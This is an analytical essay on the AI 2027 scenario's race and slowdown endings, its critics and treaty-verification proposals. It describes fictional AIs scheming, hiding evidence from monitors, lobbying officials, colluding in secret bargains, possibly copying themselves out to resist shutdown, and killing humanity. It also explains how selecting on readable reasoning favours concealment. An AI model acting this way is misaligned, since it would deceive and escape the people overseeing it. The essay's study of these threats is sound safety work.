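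Forecasters on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were more worried when *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, putting the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The writer thought the first figure was a bit high and had bet against it, but thought a blockade or other limited conflict was more likely.

The agencies' judgement and the market's odds are compatible, because a government with no plan to invade may make one later. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders start listening to the hawks because the country is falling behind in AI and has only months to respond. An assessment of Chinese plans in early 2026 is little help in predicting what the same leaders would do in that situation.

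## The vote to race or slow down, and the two endings

Both governments in *AI 2027* make plans for war, but a committee vote decides how the story ends. In October 2027, ten company leaders and American officials vote on whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. In one branch, they vote 6–4 to continue. In the other, two members switch sides, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

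### What the committee knows

The reader knows that Agent-4 is scheming against OpenBrain and intends to build the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company, but the committee has only circumstantial evidence. Tests have given odd results, and monitoring tools suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Each sign might be innocent, and the tools often raise false alarms.

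OpenBrain's researchers have also studied AIs that they deliberately misaligned, and found that the company's methods would neither fix the misalignment nor reliably detect it. Good behaviour in tests therefore proves little about Agent-4, but the finding doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centres.

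The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is weaker. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

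The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. According to the AI Futures Project, officials want more control because they worry about misalignment, job losses and how powerful a private company has become.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on Agent-4. They say that if OpenBrain keeps trusting it, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give away the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full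 speed.

Nobody in the story estimates the odds of these outcomes, but invented numbers show how the members could split. Suppose a pause would remove the risk of a takeover by Agent-4 but make a lasting Chinese lead 40 percentage points more likely. A member who thinks a Chinese lead is half as bad as a takeover should vote to pause if continuing carries more than a 20% chance of takeover. For a member who thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 40%. If both read the same memo and put the chance at 30%, the first should vote to pause and the second to continue.

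The case for continuing also depends on China controlling its own AI. DeepCent has fewer alignment experts than OpenBrain, and its AI turns out to be misaligned in both endings. If the committee expected this, it would be choosing between two runaway AIs, and beating China with Agent-4 would protect nobody. Its members don't seem to consider this possibility. They also have a personal reason to continue. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the people who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

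### The race ending

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain quickly edits the document that describes how the AI should behave and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 hides its intentions more carefully and starts to design Agent-5, using 300,000 copies of itself working at 60 times human speed. It faces the problem OpenBrain failed to solve, which is how to make a smarter AI share its maker's goals. Agent-4's own goals are a jumble, so it gives Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

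Agent-5 is ready in November 2027. At AI research, it is twice as far above the best human genius as that genius is above a typical OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain keeps its monitoring system, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to follow what Agent-5 is doing, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 can also read the company's internal messages, and it prevents any evidence that would alarm the committee from appearing. When China offers concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning.

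By December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet members and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do, for hours every day. Agent-5 behaves like a very good lobbyist, offering useful advice, trading favours and supplying arguments for what officials already want to do. The AI Futures Project deliberately gives it no power to hypnotise people. Agent-5 might blackmail someone, but only when extremely sure nobody will find out.

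AI 2027 says its plot would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That makes this stage easier to believe than most of what follows, because it depends on officials who want to beat China and have a tool that seems to help. Agent-5 could perhaps seize power at once, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. According to the scenario, this is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

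In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The economy booms, the government pays generous support to people who lose their jobs, and people mock safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Meanwhile, AI advisers in Washington and Beijing urge their governments to arm against each other. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

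The authors estimate that such a robot economy could double in about a year even without trading with the human economy, which takes about twenty years to double. One of their reference points is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is generous, since a car factory buys its steel and machine tools, and the authors admit that such growth is very hard to predict.

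In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the build-up and replace their AIs with Consensus-1, but the deal serves the two misaligned AIs. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. The robot economy keeps growing until it covers everything except the areas where people live. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors. It later fills offices with human-like creatures that approve of everything the AIs do.

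### The slowdown ending

After the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who increase the project's expertise fivefold. When the researchers question isolated copies, the copies contradict one another. The team works out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries that would help people control the next AI. The company's leaders then shut Agent-4 down and go back to older models.

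The enlarged team builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. In *AI 2027*, this makes it much less capable. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, but Safer-1 can barely make it 20 times faster. Safer-1 is also misaligned, because most of its training is the same as Agent-4's, but it can't plot much without someone noticing.

DeepCent catches up while OpenBrain spends October on a weaker model, so in November the President merges the American projects. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and have them sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. American companies hold 70% in total, but the AI Futures Project explains in a note that the other 20 points are compute that is scattered among small clusters, runs critical services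 or is too hard to secure.

The merger is legally possible because the rivals' leaders accept token payments for their chips and don't sue. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under new management and gain some influence over a company whose safety record they distrust. The rivals give up about three-fifths of their compute (30 of their 50 percentage points) within weeks. Even if their chief executives agreed, their shareholders would have good reason to sue.

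The extra chips let OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of compute.

By January 2028 the team has tried many training methods, reading the AI's written thoughts each time to see which of the intended goals it has learned. The best method produces Safer-2, which has the right goals and is easy to monitor. The AI Futures Project says in another note that Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain has lost roughly three months. DeepCent suspects its own AI is misaligned, but it has no time to spare and settles for a quick fix, which fails.

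In February, with OpenBrain slightly ahead, the President turns down the idea of a deal with China. He prefers a strategy called "We win, they lose", a slogan that AI 2027 credits to the investor Marc Andreessen. Both countries start building robots for their factories and armies. Safer-3, which people can no longer fully understand, designs Safer-4, a superintelligence that is ready in April. AIs have written most of the tests and safety arguments for it. Some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind.

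In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that has secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI. In July, the American and Chinese governments accept a treaty negotiated by their AIs, and the Chinese AI secretly agrees to betray its government. The American Vice President wins the November election easily. Over the following year, poverty disappears even in developing countries, but inequality grows enormously. The American government also uses a superintelligent surveillance system, mostly to fight real crime.

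Around 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI sabotages its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, aided by drones, and then elections. The two superintelligences have planned it for years. Similar events take place elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is named the United Nations but clearly controlled by the United States.

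### How different the endings are

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | Nobody; China asks for a pause and the President refuses | OpenBrain alone |
| For how long | Not at all | About three months, until Safer-2 matches Agent-4 |
| What pays for the pause | Nothing | The two-month lead, then the chips of five American rivals |
| When superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
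| Who controls the AI | Nobody; the AIs steer both governments | The Oversight Committee |
| What becomes of China | Its people die with everyone else in 2030 | Its government falls around 2030, and the country comes under an American-led world government |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. OpenBrain slows down once and then races again. In April 2028 it overrules the people who want more time because it fears DeepCent, as it did in the race ending when the committee voted to continue. American leaders also pass up a deal with China in both endings, in November 2027 and February 2028, both times while the US is ahead.

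Most people would not be able to tell until 2030 which ending they were living in. The two endings describe the economy of 2028 in almost the same words. People lose their jobs, but AIs in government handle the change so well that the workers are happy to be replaced. New medicines arrive every week, and the United States and China sign a popular treaty. In both endings, a formal safety argument persuades the company that its AI is safe to release or to build on, but the argument is sound in one ending and worthless in the other.

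OpenBrain therefore has to solve, between October and January, a problem that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to solve on their own. AIs do most of the intellectual work, although the people in charge don't fully trust them. Safer-2 then has to keep Safer-3 aligned, and Safer-3 has to do the same for Safer-4. If each of these three stages had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time. In *AI 2027*, the researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late.

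Even a loyal superintelligence might be loyal to the wrong people. After the merger, the Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world. A member could, for example, have the AI trained to secretly obey him. To prevent this, the full committee must approve every change to the AI's instructions, and members can read one another's conversations with it. Both parties get the same help from the AI in the 2028 election, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise tell the press.

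AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power. Members who believe in democracy might alert Congress, which could gain real influence if the committee were divided. Others might try to keep power because they fear that investigators with superintelligent help would uncover their past crimes, or because the AI offers them a nearly risk-free way to stay in charge. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible, so the hopeful ending includes a version in which at most twenty people rule the world indefinitely.

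China's superintelligent AI is a further danger, because it cares no more about people than Agent-4 did. Humanity survives because this AI is weaker than Safer-4 and prefers a guaranteed share of the resources in space to a fight. The American pause ensures that a stronger AI is on humanity's side, but it doesn't stop China from building a misaligned superintelligence.

### Would Agent-4 let itself be shut down?

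Max Harms argues in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that only the race ending is realistic. The essay gives his own views rather than the institute's. He thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", one of which is that Agent-4 lets OpenBrain switch it off. Harms expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and known what the committee might do. He thinks it would have copied itself to computers outside the company, or arranged for something to go wrong if anyone shut it down.

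The AI Futures Project argues that Agent-4 has no reason to escape while OpenBrain trusts it, because the company will soon let it design Agent-5. That makes sense in September, but by October the press has reported that Agent-4 may be out of control, and a committee is debating whether to stop using it. Agent-4 now has a motive to prepare for a shutdown, and it has the means because it still runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

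When a reader raised a similar point, Kokotajlo called it a good objection and said he had considered it before deciding to leave the story unchanged. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but less good at company politics, or that the committee might lock the shared memory before Agent-4 heard of the decision. The reader doubted the second explanation, since someone would have to plan, write and test the lock without alerting the AI in charge of security. Kokotajlo agreed that Agent-4 had plausible ways to resist, though he thought some of them risky, and said that nobody had tried them in his group's exercises.

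He also argued that an Agent-4 able to talk its way out of trouble would lead to the race ending. This is a fair answer for the scenario as a whole, but it means the slowdown ending is less likely than it looks. The AI Futures Project dropped the easy shutdown in its 2026 sequel, in which Agent-4 fights back.

### Other weak points

Harms has a more technical doubt about how OpenBrain makes Safer-2. The team judges each training method by reading the resulting AI's written thoughts, and keeps the method that gives the best results. This favours AIs with good goals, but also AIs that have learned to keep bad goals out of those thoughts. Suppose one method in ten produces an honest AI and one in twenty produces an AI that hides its aims perfectly. If the team rejects every method whose AI looks suspicious, a third of the remaining methods produce AIs that hide their aims, however many methods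 it tries.

The MIRI essay treats OpenBrain's approach as a case of what safety researchers call "The Most Forbidden Technique", which is training an AI on the signs they use to catch it misbehaving. Harms approves of some of the precautions, such as not training the AI directly to make its thoughts look nice. Still, this objection seems the most damaging one to the slowdown ending, because the team relies on Safer-2 to check Safer-3.

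Harms also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment seriously. Both are used to leading people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of the AI rather than a fundamentally different kind of AI. He expects that if only one country went back to a weaker model, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, enthusiasts would take their models to a third country. He thinks that only a worldwide ban would work and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. He does not believe an American election could stay so fair and calm while the government controlled superhuman AI.

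Harms's own forecast also differs from the race ending. He expects several American companies to be almost level, and he wouldn't be surprised if China had caught up or taken the lead by August 2027. In that case the committee would have no lead to use for a pause. He also thinks a superintelligence would not need a biological weapon to get rid of people. He agrees with the scenario's main point, that humans lose control, but his support is not entirely independent, since Larsen, one of its authors, used to do research at MIRI.

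*AI 2027* accepts much of the criticism. It says the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and shows how humanity might muddle through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It recommends neither ending. It also says OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown, and invites both companies to write ten pages on how they expect it to go.

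This reply clarifies what the authors want, but it doesn't make the slowdown ending more plausible. That ending is their best guess at how humans could stay in control, though they wouldn't advise anyone to aim for it.

### Ten endings instead of two

*AI 2027* links how the committee votes to whether the AI turns out to be safe, although these are separate questions. The story shows only two of the four possible combinations. The committee might also vote to continue and Agent-4 turn out to be harmless, or it might vote to slow down and still fail to align the next AI, which would lead to something like the race ending a few months later. Without these cases, a reader could easily conclude that the vote alone determines the outcome.

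A set of European scenarios separates decisions from luck more clearly. In *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tell five stories, each with two endings. They consulted experts, listed the factors that might shape the future of AI and looked for combinations that fit together. According to CFG's *The future of AI*, the stories differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many develop the most advanced systems.

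In "Plateau", for example, the ending depends on whether a huge training run works. If it disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap and useful AI spreads anyway. If it succeeds, another company soon publishes a similar model, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of hacking. The story's premise is that progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which has not happened. In "Big AI", a few American companies become so dominant that, in one ending, even governments can't challenge them.

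"Diplomacy" comes closest to the slowdown ending. In late 2027 an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 from scams before its developer and the American military shut it down. The incident convinces the public and the governments of the danger, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has to act on test results that few people have seen. In 2029 an American company says it can no longer make its newest model safe enough and asks for a ban. Washington and Beijing agree only to keep more capable models off the market, and both keep developing them in private.

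Both endings of "Diplomacy" follow from that agreement. In one, researchers find a way to detect deception in October 2029 and a method for preventing AI scheming six months later. By late 2031 dozens of countries have signed a treaty under which companies need a licence for advanced AI and pay a 25% tax. In the other ending, AIs stop reasoning in readable text, outside researchers can't study the newest models because companies aren't allowed to release them, and safety work falls behind. In July 2031 the head of the leading company urges a new President to rethink the restrictions. Washington soon allows a one-year trial of its AI researchers, and Beijing does the same within days.

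The policy is the same in both endings until 2029, and what happens next depends largely on whether the research succeeds. The second ending resembles one of the combinations missing from *AI 2027*, in which governments show some restraint but nobody solves the technical problem. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, successful researchers need about two years after the Nova incident, compared with three months for OpenBrain's researchers in *AI 2027*.

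The "Arms Race" scenario resembles the earlier chapters of *AI 2027*, with a Chinese theft of model weights and a guarded AI zone near the Three Gorges Dam. American officials keep quiet about the theft and retaliate in secret. A proposed pause fails because neither side can check what the other is doing. The scenario ends either in a war between the two countries or in an uneasy balance between rival blocs. *AI 2027* has neither outcome, since its AIs always reach an agreement before a war begins.

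In the fifth scenario, "Take-off", AI improves itself so quickly that decades of progress fit into months. AI World summarises the main danger as AI outrunning human oversight entirely. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has a "Take-off" scenario, in which misaligned AI poses severe risks and countries or companies neglect safety because they are racing. The UK government is now planning for some of the conditions that lead to the "race" ending, although it presents them as one possibility among several. CFG likewise designed its scenarios to help officials test their policies, so the number of good endings is not evidence of how likely a good outcome is.

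## Arms-control talks and how a treaty would be checked

In *AI 2027*, China first asks for an arms-control treaty in August 2027. Several attempts at a deal fail before it gets one, in July 2028 in the slowdown ending and in 2029 in the race ending. Both treaties rely on an AI called Consensus-1 to enforce them, and some of the people who sign each one don't understand what they are agreeing to.

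### Who asks and who refuses

The AI Futures Project has the two sides discuss or consider a deal seven times:

| Date | Who is ahead | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | The US, by two months | China approaches American diplomats and gets nowhere |
| November 2027 (race) | The US, by three months | China offers large concessions for a pause; the President refuses |
| December 2027 (slowdown) | Neither, but the US has five times the compute | China wants both sides to slow down; they do nothing |
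| February 2028 (slowdown) | The US, slightly | Safer-3 suggests a deal as one option; the President prefers to race |
| June 2028 (slowdown) | The US | A summit ends in an argument about China's AI |
| July 2028 (slowdown) | The US | China's AI makes an offer to America's; both governments accept a treaty |
| 2029 (race) | Neither government; the AIs are in control | The AIs propose a treaty; both governments accept |

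China asks for arms-control talks because it is behind. Washington refuses because it would rather extend its lead than use it to bargain. American diplomats do study a treaty in August 2027, including whether the two countries could halt research together if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue, and how each would monitor the other. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the old nuclear treaties offer a starting point.

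By November in the race ending, most Americans want their government to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

To appeal to both countries, a deal would have to reduce a danger they share. Suppose the winner of the race gets a prize worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and the United States has an 80% chance of winning. With no risk of disaster, the race is worth 80 to the United States and 20 to China, so any deal that gives one side more gives the other less. Now add a 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster, such as nuclear war or an AI takeover, that leaves both with nothing. The race is then worth 72 to the United States and 18 to China, and a deal that avoided the disaster and split the prize 76 to 24 would leave both better off.

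In November the General Secretary believes in the danger and the President doesn't, partly because Agent-5 hides the evidence from OpenBrain's committee. They could still reach a deal despite this disagreement. If China put the chance of disaster at 50%, the race would be worth only 10 to it, and it might settle for 15. That would leave the US 85, more than even a President who saw no danger at all could expect from racing. If the Chinese offer was as generous as it sounds, the President's refusal makes sense only if he doubted that China would keep its word.

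In the slowdown ending, the same doubt about enforcement decides the outcome of the December 2027 talks. Diplomats consider five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research into one international project, or creating a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor alignment and dangerous uses. Engineers on both sides think they could enforce an agreement, but their governments aren't convinced.

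The two AIs are about equally capable at this point, but both governments expect America's extra chips to put it ahead again, which makes a deal harder to reach. Washington tightens export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware that can, among other things, report their location. Similar hardware could help enforce a treaty, though China would have little reason to trust devices it had no part in designing.

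At the summit in June 2028, some American delegates get advice from Safer-4 through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and that they can prove it if China lets them examine the model's weights. China suspects a trick. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. When the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security in those data centres, the conversation breaks down.

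In this case, DeepCent-2 controls the computers that run the tests, so the Chinese government can't find out the truth about its own AI, even though it presumably wants to and nobody is hiding any chips.

A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They also write a public treaty that gives both governments practically everything they want and requires almost no concessions from the United States. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. The United States finally agrees, as does China, because the AIs make a good case that each side can check the other, the pace of events worries both governments, and the public wants a deal.

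### Four ways to catch a cheat

The AI Futures Project describes four ways the two countries could check on each other. The simplest is to leave it to the intelligence agencies, which would use spies, hackers and satellites to look for large training runs. This interrupts nobody's work, but finding nothing proves little, because a country could train an AI in a hidden, tightly secured data centre. The project considers this the weakest method. In the scenario, it would be weaker still for China, because its last spy at OpenBrain is caught in August 2027.

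Both countries could also agree to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. This check is the most reliable of the four because it is simple. It is also extremely expensive, since the chips can't do any other work while they are off. It covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and each side would assume that the other had a few hidden clusters.

The AI Futures Project thinks such clusters might not matter much at first, because a cluster with 5% of the former compute would do research only about 5% as fast. But that research would be faster in absolute terms if the pause began later. In mid-2026 of the story, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is about 1.5, so a cheater with 5% of its compute and a copy of its AI would improve algorithms at 7.5% of the company's pace before AI could help. The same cheater would work at 1.25 times that pace in August 2027, when the multiplier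 is 25, and at 2.5 times that pace in September, when it is 50. Inspectors would therefore need to find more of the hidden chips if the pause began later.

A longer shutdown would favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying, because with all the declared chips off, research would continue only on hidden ones.

Monitoring devices attached to the chips would let the declared data centres keep working. First, each country registers its advanced AI chips with the other. Engineers from both countries then design a device that detects what a chip is doing, and seal it in a secure box with the chip. The device either reports this to the other country or itself checks that the work complies with the treaty. Inspectors return regularly to look for signs of tampering.

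This method could prove that the registered chips weren't training a forbidden AI, and it would lose far less computing time than a shutdown. But each government would have to let its rival help design equipment for its most important data centres and supervise the installation. Hidden chips would also be less dangerous than under a shutdown. If a country hid 5% of its compute, the other 95% would still be running approved AI, with 19 times as many chips as the secret project. The approved AIs might be safer but less capable at first, though the AI Futures Project expects their advantage in chips to outweigh this.

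The weak point is tampering. In the story, mainly the AIs are confident that they can build a box that resists it. But the AIs on both sides are misaligned at the time of the December 2027 talks, though OpenBrain's researchers can read theirs closely. Neither government could safely rely on its AI's assurance that the box is secure.

AI might also make reliable lie detectors possible, which today's are not. Each country could then ask the other's officials whether their government was breaking the treaty. This is the only one of the four methods that could reveal a hidden data centre without anyone having to look for it. But it would show only what the officials believed, and a government could send people who hadn't been told about any violations. False accusations would also become more likely as more officials were questioned. If a detector wrongly flagged honest people 5% of the time,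 testing ten honest officials would produce at least one false accusation about 40% of the time.

Politicians would also resist a lie detector because it would make it harder for them to lie, and the two countries would have to agree on who built it. The AI Futures Project concludes that the White House probably couldn't use one to warn China about DeepCent-2, because Chinese leaders wouldn't trust an American machine and DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

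### An emergency shutdown

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel, a treaty comes before the technology to check it. A bargain among three AIs leads to the treaty in December 2027, but the AIs estimate that the special chips for Consensus-1 will take nearly a year to make. Until then, governments rely on measures that an inspector can check by looking. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Training a large AI requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so without the cables the chips can answer users' questions but can't train a new model.

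In Steven's scenario, 13% of the world's AI compute served outside users before the treaty. Even if every remaining chip serves them afterwards, they have almost a quarter less capacity than before. Companies limit how much each customer can use and withdraw their most expensive models for a time. Some people fear economic collapse, and governments discuss leaving the treaty.

Intelligence agencies hope to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total. That would still be half as much compute as remains legally in use, and the hidden chips could keep their fast cables. If one country controlled most of these chips, it would have the only large training cluster in the world. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of all those sold worldwide. Beijing could declare the smuggled chips in a treaty, but Washington would have no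 complete sales records to check the number against.

The AI Futures Project's 2040 plan is more optimistic. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project thinks that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

In the sequel, the worst of the shutdown lasts only a few months. By spring 2028, engineers have fitted the large data centres with tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that nobody is training an AI. The cables are reconnected, the first treaty chips arrive, and more data centres gradually reopen. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress.

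Steven notes that these measures work only because people invested in them beforehand. In the story, the US government starts spending heavily on verification in late October, about two months before the treaty takes effect. That is very little time to develop any new hardware, let alone a device that a hostile superpower has to trust.

### An AI that enforces the treaty

Consensus-1 is meant to make trust unnecessary. The American and Chinese AIs design it together to enforce the treaty above all else, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Factories switch to making these chips, and both countries gradually replace their old ones at the same rate, so that neither gains by stopping halfway. Inspectors watch the replacement in each country.

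A country that breaks the treaty after this replacement has begun will have to fight part of its own infrastructure. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which each country starts with 100 units of compute and the replacement is 30% complete. The country that breaks the treaty still controls 70 units, but it faces the 30 at home that now run Consensus-1 and all 100 of the other country's, a total of 130.

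But the two countries in the story aren't equal. In December 2027, OpenBrain has 50% of the world's AI compute and China 10%. If that ratio still held when the replacement began, and strength depended only on compute, the balance would look like this:

| Share of chips replaced | If the US breaks the treaty | If China breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 10 | 10 against 50 |
| 30% | 35 against 25 | 7 against 53 |
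| 40% | 30 against 30 | 6 against 54 |
| 50% | 25 against 35 | 5 against 55 |
| 80% | 10 against 50 | 2 against 58 |

China would start with less compute than the United States, which could break the treaty and still have more compute on its side until 40% of the chips had been replaced. In general, a country with *A* units of compute keeps its advantage over one with *B* units until the replaced share reaches (*A* − *B*)/2*A*. The weaker country therefore has to trust the stronger one for the first part of the process, which the AI Futures Project expects to take several months. Replacing the most important chips first, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would shorten this period. China's nuclear weapons would give it some protection throughout.

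The two countries don't have to find every chip before they start the replacement, because hidden data centres matter less as it goes on. Once most of a country's computers run Consensus-1, they will search for the hidden ones and expose them. With the other methods, foreign inspectors or spies have to do this.

The AI Futures Project says that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a written specification can also align it to a treaty. The device works equally well in both endings, but its designers have different goals in each. In the slowdown ending, one designer, Safer-4, is loyal to its American masters. The other, DeepCent-2, cares little about Earth and accepts a share of space. Consensus-1 holds both AIs to that bargain, and people survive because Safer-4 was on their side when it was made.

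In the race ending, nobody represents humanity in the design of Consensus-1. The governments believe it will want both countries to flourish, but it serves Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. Once it has replaced them, it has no rival. A failed treaty would have been safer for people, because two misaligned AIs that distrusted each other might have had to keep competing for human support.

In the race ending, international inspectors approve the replacement, and they are right to by the treaty's own standards. They can confirm that a chip runs only Consensus-1, but they can't check what goals Consensus-1 has. China's leaders make the same mistake in the slowdown ending. The treaty's verification works, but the treaty conceals a second agreement that causes them to lose power around 2030.

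Steven explains that leaders in the sequel fall for this too because the AIs are far cleverer than they are, the only obvious alternative is war, and they think the treaty is much narrower than it is. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many countries, but ran into problems with both. He isn't sure whether this reflects reality or a lack of imagination. An AI that enforces treaties may just be a convenient way to end a story in which no human institution can act fast enough.

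### A draft treaty for people to enforce

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty meant to be enforceable without superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One of them, David Abecassis, doubts that threats of sabotage can stop a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress before AI can automate AI research, possibly for decades. In the *AI 2027* scenario, that would mean acting before March 2027.

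The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. The main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

These limits are very low. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the treaty would permit, and training DeepSeek's R1 about four times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. People could keep using existing models, so the treaty would disrupt daily life much less than the shutdown in the sequel.

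To enforce the limits, the coalition would first find the existing chips. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblower tips, surprise inspections and spying. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then monitor whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

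A low limit also makes small hidden clusters matter more. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, about 800 of them could reach the prohibited level in a month, and eight, the number in a typical server, could reach the level that needs approval. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, smugglers have already brought enough chips into China for about 800 clusters of 800 chips each. Today's best models do need thousands of chips, which is why Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical, but their own limits would require inspectors to find much smaller projects.

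Limits on compute also become less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 halved every year, an equally good model would fit under the limit in a little over four years. With the multiplier of 50 that OpenBrain reaches in September 2027, it would take about a month. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because an idea takes up no space and uses no electricity. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that it can be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

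Countries that broke the rules or refused to join could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt their AI projects, which could include destroying infrastructure, according to Scher's talk. The treaty would therefore need some of the same threats as MAIM, but governments would agree on the rules before anyone had to carry out a threat.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They also estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United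 States and China might last a couple of years.

The treaty's drafters think it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that the political will did not yet exist. *AI 2027* suggests why that will might be slow to appear. The treaty would require the country that is ahead to give up its lead, and American leaders in the story refuse to do so each time they have the choice.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

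The real talks have been friendlier than those in *AI 2027*, but much less ambitious. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. After the summit, the White House announced that the two countries would create this channel and hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

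*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts about the talks. The texts are almost identical, except that the American one uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one uses "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use his term.

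A more serious problem is that neither side has explained what counts as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. A hotline is useful only if both governments are willing to admit to an accident. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-4 without the Americans noticing, and in the slowdown ending, China's leaders don't know that their own AI is misaligned. A hotline would not have helped in either case, because China was hiding the theft in the first and unaware of the misalignment in the second.

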